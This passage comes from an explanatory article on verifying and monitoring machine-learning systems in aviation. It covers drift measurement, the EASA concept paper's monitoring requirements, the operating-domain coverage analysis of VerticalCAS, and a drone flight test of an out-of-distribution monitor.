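where P(x) is the expected share of condition x and Q(x) its share in the test data. For drift, P can be the live traffic. If 20% of test drives took place at night but 50% of live drives do, the divergence is 0.22 with natural logarithms. Stefani and colleagues class values between 0.15 and 0.30 as moderate and recommend targeted sampling or other mitigation. They offer these ranges as engineering guidance, not regulatory limits.

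They found the more familiar chi-squared test unsuitable for their large datasets. With enough data, such a test can flag even a trivial difference as statistically significant. But their method checks one parameter at a time, so it wouldn't detect that fog and night had begun to occur together if neither had become more common overall.

### What aviation guidance asks for

In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out what it expects from developers. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA leaves more advanced automation for later. Developers can use this provisional guidance until formal rules exist.

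EASA wants developers to build systems that can monitor:

- whether inputs stay within the operating domain, in both range and distribution;
- whether outputs stay within the specified performance limits;
- whether the system's confidence in its outputs stays at the specified level.

The system should also output these monitoring results so they can be recorded. The records should be detailed enough to determine when each deviation happened and how severe it was, reconstruct the inputs and outputs around it, and identify long-term trends. EASA says developers should look for changes such as drift from the original assumptions about the domain. It does not currently accept systems that continue to learn in operation, so a model can't retrain itself on flagged inputs.

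The concept paper also covers testing before deployment. It suggests checking whether data are complete by, for example, dividing the input space into cells and counting the data points in each. But EASA expects most assessments to need several methods and extensive expert judgement. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. It planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

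Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* that the concept paper calls for test data that cover the whole operating domain but doesn't settle how to demonstrate this coverage. Their method combines related parameters where possible, removes impossible or harmless combinations, divides the remaining space into cells, and lists every cell that no test scenario reached.

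Stefani and colleagues tried the method on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Five variables describe each encounter: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. Dividing these into intervals gives 55,296,000 cells. They treat the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice as single values, which leaves 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 cells.

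They then remove encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, and those in which they are too far apart to collide in time. If τ is the number of seconds until the closest approach, the largest relevant difference in altitude, in feet, is

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ).

Here a separation of 100 feet counts as a near collision, and the fastest climb or descent is 53.3 feet per second, so with 10 seconds left, only altitude differences up to 633 feet matter. These rules leave 76,416 cells.

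The 1.97 million data points from existing simulations covered only 2,001 of the remaining cells, or 2.62%. Such low coverage is unsurprising because the simulations weren't designed for coverage, but it shows that a large number of tests can leave most of a domain untested. Filling every cell is also a much stricter requirement than pairwise coverage, since the same three variables have only 11,120 pairs of intervals.

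The smaller space depends on the assumption that the other aircraft flies level. If it can climb or descend, the two aircraft can approach each other faster, and more encounters become relevant. Besides the list of covered cells, a live monitor would need a rule for the encounters that Stefani and colleagues excluded as harmless, because these can still occur in flight. They call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety, because one scenario is enough to cover a cell even if the system responds badly to it.

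### A monitor in flight tests

Torens and colleagues tested a monitor on a drone in October 2022. The drone stood in for an air taxi that uses a camera and a neural network to check whether anyone is on its landing area. One part of the monitor checked whether the drone was within its operating domain: an altitude of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of up to 10 metres per second, a camera angle within 10 degrees of vertical, and a permitted area. The other part compared each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a rough measure of contrast) and number of edges with those of the training images.

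A safety switch treated the network's detections as trustworthy only if neither part raised an alarm. An operator on the ground saw the detections and alarms on live video, while a separate flight controller flew the drone. A stricter cutoff for unusual images should make the remaining detections more accurate, but it leaves the operator without a usable detection more often.

The drone made 12 flights, all but the first over mannequins, and recorded 6,993 images. On some flights, the researchers deliberately took it outside the operating domain by flying at 10 or 80 metres, reaching 15 metres per second or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. For the last flight, they put adhesive tape over the lens to blur the images. Torens and colleagues conclude that monitoring the domain can improve performance and safety.

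This was a staged trial at one airfield, with faults the researchers chose in advance, so it can't show how often the monitor would raise false alarms in regular service or how operators would respond to them. Hodge and colleagues report that researchers have done only limited work on verifying OOD detectors in safety-critical uses.
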